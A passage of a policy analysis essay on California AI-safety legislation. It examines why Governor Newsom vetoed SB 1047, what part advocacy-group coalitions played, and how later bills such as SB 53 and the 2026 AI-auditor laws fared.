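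Several commentators thought Newsom had given in to the industry. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called the veto the result of a pressure campaign, and Transformer said he had presidential ambitions and didn't want to alienate rich donors. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, made the same argument in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, saying that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for someone who might run for president within eight years. All three inferred his motive from his interests and had no direct evidence of why he vetoed the bill. Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate at the time, so a Newsom presidential campaign looked distant.

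Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that uncertainty might have been enough to prompt the veto. Few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and with so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have seemed the safer choice. This fits Newsom's remark about the last person on the phone.

Newsom's stated concern for California's lead in AI explains the veto at least as well as the pressure on him does. He raised it at Dreamforce, began his veto message by noting that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and had used a similar argument about driverless trucks. He could have reached this view without being pressed, but he had spent decades among technology executives and investors who shared it, so it is hard to separate his convictions from their influence.

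Newsom's decision to sign Wiener's new bill, SB 53, in September 2025 doesn't settle the question either. The bill was narrower than SB 1047, as someone with sincere objections to SB 1047 would have wanted. But the major AI companies were not publicly opposing it by then, according to Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025), so he also no longer had to defy most of the industry to sign it.

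## Did the silence or doubts of ethics-aligned groups help cause the veto?

The claim depends on whether Newsom would have been more likely to sign SB 1047 if more ethics-aligned groups had backed it or if the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had dropped its doubts about the bill.

Any answer is mostly conjecture. Commentators usually attributed the veto to industry pressure, Newsom's ambitions or his uncertainty about the bill's effects. Astral Codex Ten came closer to this explanation when it raised the possibility that suspicion on the left had kept the two movements from working together, but regret over a lost alliance does not imply a belief that it would have saved the bill.

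One can also argue that no coalition could have rescued the bill as written, because Newsom may have vetoed it for being too broad. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, that Newsom was wise to reject a bill that tried to do so much. Ball listed liability rules, identity checks at data centres, audits, a new regulator, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and complained that people had seriously debated only the liability rules.

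Ethics-aligned groups could have affected Governor Newsom's decision by pressing him to sign the bill, supplying arguments he used against it, or making it easier for others to oppose it.

### Would their support have added much pressure?

By September, SAG-AFTRA, SEIU California, the National Organization for Women and a national parents' group were already urging Newsom to sign the bill, and polls suggested that most voters agreed with them. EFF had far fewer members than the actors' union, so its support would have added relatively few people to that side. None of the groups that withheld support had an obvious way to punish a governor in his final term.

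Ethics-aligned groups such as EFF and the ACLU could have offered expertise that the actors lacked. Newsom's most specific worry at the Dreamforce conference was the bill's effect on open-source software. If EFF had told him the bill was safe for open-source developers, he would have had good reason to listen, because EFF often defends programmers against the government. The ACLU could have reassured him about civil liberties.

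But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) didn't think the bill was safe. In its March letter, it called the bill's goals "broad, unwieldy, and difficult to address in a single measure" and wanted Wiener to keep only the computing cluster, so winning its support would have meant giving up the safety rules. The Transparency Coalition wanted stiffer enforcement, which would have made the companies angrier. The claim makes more sense for groups that said nothing, such as Consumer Reports and the Greenlining Institute, since they might have endorsed the bill without asking for changes.

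Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even if ethics-aligned groups had backed it. In 2025, he vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work sponsored by labour advocates, and AB 1064, a bill on children and chatbots sponsored by children's advocates. If those sponsors couldn't get his signature on their own bills, a letter supporting SB 1047 from a group with other priorities probably wouldn't have got it either.

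The claim is most plausible if Newsom was very close to signing, but he never said how close he came. If the last caller mattered as much as he had suggested, a call from someone he trusted at a civil-rights group might have changed his mind.

### Did they supply Newsom's arguments?

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data sounds like one a civil-rights group would make. AB 2930, the algorithmic discrimination bill, dealt with decisions of that kind.

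But business groups had used nearly the same words. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a letter in which CalChamber objected that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". EFF's March letter did not use the phrase "high-risk" or ask for rules on particular settings.

The table compares Newsom's main objections with what the two organisations had told legislators or the public.

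| Newsom's objection | EFF | CalChamber |
|---|---|---|
| The bill ignores high-risk settings | No direct match, though EFF wanted more attention to present harms | Close match |
| It ignores critical decisions and sensitive data | No match; EFF's privacy complaint was about cloud customers' records | No separate match |
| Small models may be just as dangerous | No match | Close match |
| It could hold back innovation | Partial match: only the richest companies might manage to comply | Close match |
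| It lacks an empirical basis | Partial match: developers can't be expected to predict the future | Partial match: it publicised researchers who called risk forecasts unscientific |

CalChamber's objections were clearly closer to Newsom's, but that doesn't prove he took his from CalChamber. Regulating AI by its uses was a common idea. Ball gave the European Union's AI Act and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as examples. The committee's June analysis had quoted the Blueprint at length, including its call for extra protection in "sensitive domains" such as health, work and criminal justice.

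The analysis also quoted TechEquity's principles, but the committee's staff used them to argue for regulation. TechEquity later supported SB 1047, which shows that a group could care about high-risk uses and still want the bill.

Newsom didn't need EFF or CalChamber to suggest the approach, because he had already tried it. According to Hyperdimensional, one of his executive orders had led the state to make would-be contractors document their uses of generative AI.

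Newsom's signing of SB 53 in 2025 also suggests that this objection wasn't decisive. That law applies to the largest models whether or not anyone uses them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Its poor targeting may have mattered less to him because it requires so little of developers. But if so, his main problem with SB 1047 was how much it required, a complaint that came more from industry than from civil-rights groups.

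### Did they make it easier for others to oppose the bill?

Politicians sometimes find it easier to oppose a bill when a respected advocacy group has doubts about it. Zoe Lofgren and other House Democrats complained that SB 1047 neglected present harms, but two of Lofgren's letters cited no civil-rights or privacy organisation.

Newsom doesn't seem to have relied on such groups either. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing the following September, reprints a long passage from his veto message. In that passage, he pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute and his own administration, and named no advocacy group.

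Context Fund, one of the eight organisations that asked Newsom for a veto on 27 August, put a copy of EFF's letter on its website. This is slight evidence that the letter influenced the veto, since posting it online doesn't show that anyone in the governor's office read it.

Silence could have helped opponents indirectly. If the ACLU, Consumer Reports and the Greenlining Institute had all endorsed SB 1047, Lofgren and the Los Angeles chamber of commerce would have found it harder to argue that the bill distracted lawmakers from addressing discrimination.

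This is plausible, but SEIU California, TechEquity and the Latino Community Foundation had all registered their support before Lofgren wrote, and she opposed the bill anyway. She also had several other objections, most of them shared with industry. A few more endorsements might have removed one of her arguments without changing her position, let alone Newsom's.

### How did later AI bills fare?

If support from these groups carried much weight with Newsom, the later AI bills they backed should have done better than SB 1047. The table shows five of those bills.

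| Bill | Main content | Supporters | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Largest AI developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | AI safety, privacy and children's groups, unions, Anthropic | Five business groups, and four more unless amended | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| SB 7 | Employers may not rely primarily on automated systems to discipline or fire workers | California Federation of Labor Unions (sponsor) | CalChamber | Vetoed 2025 |
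| AB 1064 | Companies may not offer children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations | Common Sense Media (sponsor) | Technology industry | Vetoed 13 October 2025 |
| SB 813 | State sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems | Fathom (sponsor), Oakland Privacy, Transparency Coalition, OpenAI | TechNet, Business Software Alliance; CalChamber unless amended | Signed 9 September 2026 |
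| AB 1405 | State keeps a register of AI auditors | Transparency Coalition, OpenAI | CalChamber, TechNet, Business Software Alliance | Signed 9 September 2026 |

SB 7 is a useful comparison because it had a powerful sponsor and dealt with a present harm. The office of Senator McNerney, its author, presented it as protection against "robo bosses" that could fire people without human oversight. CalChamber labelled it a "Cost Driver" and warned of litigation and onerous procedures for employers of every size (CalChamber Alert, *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves*, 2025).

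SB 7 passed the Senate 28–9 and the Assembly 45–17, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 7*. SB 1047 had passed 30–9 and 48–16. The bills had different sponsors and dealt with different kinds of harm, but they won similar support in the legislature, and Newsom vetoed both.

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The bill barred employers from relying "solely", rather than primarily, on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to *SB 947* (2026), by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment. An employer could therefore give the software's recommendation more weight, as long as a person had some part in the decision. Consumer and civil-rights groups had feared a similar loophole in AB 2930.

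Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Lorena Gonzalez of the labour federation praised him for it and three other workplace bills. The federation had wanted such a law in both years, but the 2026 version required less of employers.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 as well as SB 7. AB 1064 was sponsored by Common Sense Media, the children's group that had taken no known position on SB 1047. The same year, Newsom signed SB 243, a milder law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if users might otherwise take it for a person, and to have a plan for responding when someone talks of suicide.

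Common Sense Media's founder then proposed a ballot initiative to let voters decide without Newsom. OpenAI proposed a competing one, and in January 2026 the two organisations agreed on a compromise. They put the compromise on hold the next month to negotiate with the legislature, and in September Newsom signed several laws to protect children from chatbots. The threat of a ballot campaign may have given Common Sense Media more influence than it had as a bill's sponsor. No ethics-aligned group is known to have considered anything as forceful for SB 1047.

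### What happened to outside audits?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists four bills after SB 1047 that lost a requirement for outside audits on their way through the legislature: SB 53, AB 1064, SB 243 and SB 503 (on bias in healthcare AI). Legislators thus dropped audits from bills about children and discrimination as well as from a bill about catastrophic risk.

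CalChamber and three other business groups complained that there were too few qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards for them. The same practical objection applied to SB 1047's audits. The two laws signed in September 2026 tried to address it by creating a profession of AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them.

AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not carry out audits covered by the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. SB 813 sets criteria for "independent verification organisations", more specialised auditors that can assess whether a system is safe. McNerney had presented the bill's standards as voluntary.

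The Transparency Coalition, which had called the weakened SB 1047 a lapdog, supported both laws. Citizen Portal reports that co-founder Rob Eleveld told legislators AI needed outside checks like those on company accounts, and called AB 1405 "a good first step". CalChamber's witness called AB 1405 premature. The Business Software Alliance (2025) also opposed it, and later argued that both laws would add California rules while national and international standards were still developing.

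In July 2026, the committee listed only ten organisations and four academics in support of SB 813. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, would support it only if McNerney amended it. Encode wanted legislators as well as the governor to appoint members of the commission proposed in that version of the bill, and McNerney agreed.

OpenAI supported both laws by the time Newsom signed them. It still wanted national rules, as it had when it opposed SB 1047, but it no longer treated that as a reason to oppose these state laws. Newsom was therefore willing to sign bills with fewer supporters than SB 1047 when they imposed lighter duties and a leading AI company supported them.

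### SB 53 and its wider coalition

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a law on catastrophic risk, is the best evidence for the view that a broader coalition helps. Many more privacy and children's groups supported it than had supported SB 1047.

Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action remained sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The committee's list from 11 September 2025 has 54 supporters, counting Encode once although it appears three times, up from 39 on the committee's June 2024 list for SB 1047.

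Only about a quarter of the 54 had registered full support for SB 1047 by July 2024. The newcomers included Common Sense Media, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Public Interest Privacy Center. Oakland Privacy moved from "support if amended" to full support. The California Federation of Labor Unions was on this list but not on the committees' lists in 2024.

The Transparency Coalition also supported SB 53, although the bill gave the state fewer powers than the version of SB 1047 the coalition had criticised. It may have decided that a weak law was better than none, or it may have liked that the bill was mainly about disclosure, the subject it cared about most.

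But about 70% of SB 1047's supporters from July 2024 were missing from the new, larger coalition, including many small startups and investors. Some may not have written again, as happened between hearings in 2024.

Several important groups were also not registered supporters of SB 53: the ACLU, EFF, Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Greenlining Institute, Color of Change, and the research institutes AI Now and DAIR. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so he didn't need their registered support for a law on catastrophic risk, at least not for a mild one.

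In a letter dated 24 September 2025 and published by Encode (2025), 23 organisations asked Newsom to sign SB 53. The list of signatories shows how far the campaign had moved towards groups that worry about children and social media. It included Mothers Against Media Addiction, Rights4Girls and a suicide-prevention group. Only three signatories are known to have backed SB 1047: Encode, ParentsTogether Action and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

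They told Newsom that policymakers had failed to foresee the effects of social media when it began, and that the same companies were now leading in AI. If the rules in SB 53 had existed then, they argued, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar could have come forward years earlier. This was a good argument for whistleblower protection but a weaker one for the rest of SB 53. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and most of the harm that social media has done to children would not have met that threshold.

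The groups also reminded Newsom that his own working group had recommended much of what the bill contained. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media made the same point in the Office of Senator Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, where he credited the governor's experts along with Wiener. According to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*, Newsom had until 12 October to decide. He signed the bill five days after the letter.

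### How much lighter was SB 53?

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It required much less of them than SB 1047 would have.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | Not forbidden |
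| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the thresholds | A state board | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

SB 53 requires a company to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but doesn't specify how safe its models have to be. The state can fine a company for failing to do what it promised. The maximum fine per violation is a tenth of what a developer with a $100 million model could have paid for a first violation of SB 1047. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

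Late amendments weakened an earlier version by removing audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and taking contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

In its letter to the committee, Anthropic welcomed the lighter approach of requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that, without a law, developers might cut back their safety work because of competition.

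Opponents had softened as well. CalChamber, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, joined TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association in opposing SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. They thanked him for recent improvements and asked for narrower changes, such as giving companies 60 days to correct a violation before the state could fine them.

They still complained that a small developer could build a dangerous model. The governor's working group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom signed the bill even though he had objected in 2024 to a law that left out smaller models.

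### Why the coalition can't take all the credit

Several things changed between the veto and SB 53, and any of them could have made Newsom more willing to sign. SB 53 had a larger coalition behind it and imposed lighter duties. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large AI companies stopped opposing it publicly. Newsom also had a report from a working group of experts he had chosen. The group had found growing evidence that AI could help novices with biological and other weapons, which partly met his demand for firmer evidence.

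They also affected one another. Lighter duties helped win over Anthropic and probably eased CalChamber's concerns. The working group's report gave children's groups an argument that Newsom could hardly dismiss. The coalition may have grown partly because the bill looked likely to pass.

Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener tailored SB 53 to win Newsom's support. The Governor of California (2025) highlighted the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations for updating the law. These addressed Newsom's 2024 complaint that regulation had to adapt.

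A fair test of the coalition's effect would need a bill with SB 1047's duties and SB 53's supporters, and California has never had one. SB 7 and SB 947 are the closest test of the effect of a bill's content, because the labour federation backed both and the main change from SB 7 to SB 947 was a weaker rule. But the bills were a year apart, and Newsom may have become more worried about AI at work in that time. In May 2026, he issued an executive order to prepare workers for disruption by AI.

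There are too few bills to rule out a modest effect from the coalition. Children's and privacy groups may have made it easier for Newsom to present SB 53 as a law for ordinary Californians. But he rejected demanding bills backed by quite different coalitions and signed milder ones, which suggests that he cared more about what a bill required than about who supported it.

### Did the AI safety movement form a "popular front"?

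Some of SB 1047's supporters considered a broader alliance after the veto. Ball quoted a post on X by Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has ties to effective altruism. Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction from AI should join "a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". The bill would combine SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

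Wiblin was asking a question, and Ball presented it as one plausible strategy. Ball thought it could work, since the public was uneasy about AI and politicians were eager to regulate it. But he advised against it because he saw the AI safety movement as mostly friendly to technology and feared it would become "just another generic left-wing cause". He suggested instead splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules.

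Others drew lessons from the veto that had little to do with allies. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, thought the early bill's perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language had caused unnecessary trouble. They wanted future bills to build on developers' existing duty of reasonable care and to keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, which lets companies develop their own safety practices but makes them disclose and follow certain minimum rules. Newsom's working group, co-led by the president of their employer, the Carnegie Endowment, later used the same phrase for its own recommendations.

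California's legislation mostly followed Ball's approach. SB 53 contained the transparency rules, the whistleblower protections and another plan for CalCompute, and the auditing laws came a year later. Workers' groups and children's advocates pursued separate bills, and Wiener never combined all their demands in one law.

But the alliance also grew, which Ball had hoped to avoid. Encode campaigned for SB 53 alongside groups that mainly opposed social media, and the bill's listed supporters included both the labour federation and AI safety organisations. In 2026, Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction backed SB 813 with the Alliance for Secure AI, which wanted consistent safety testing for advanced models.
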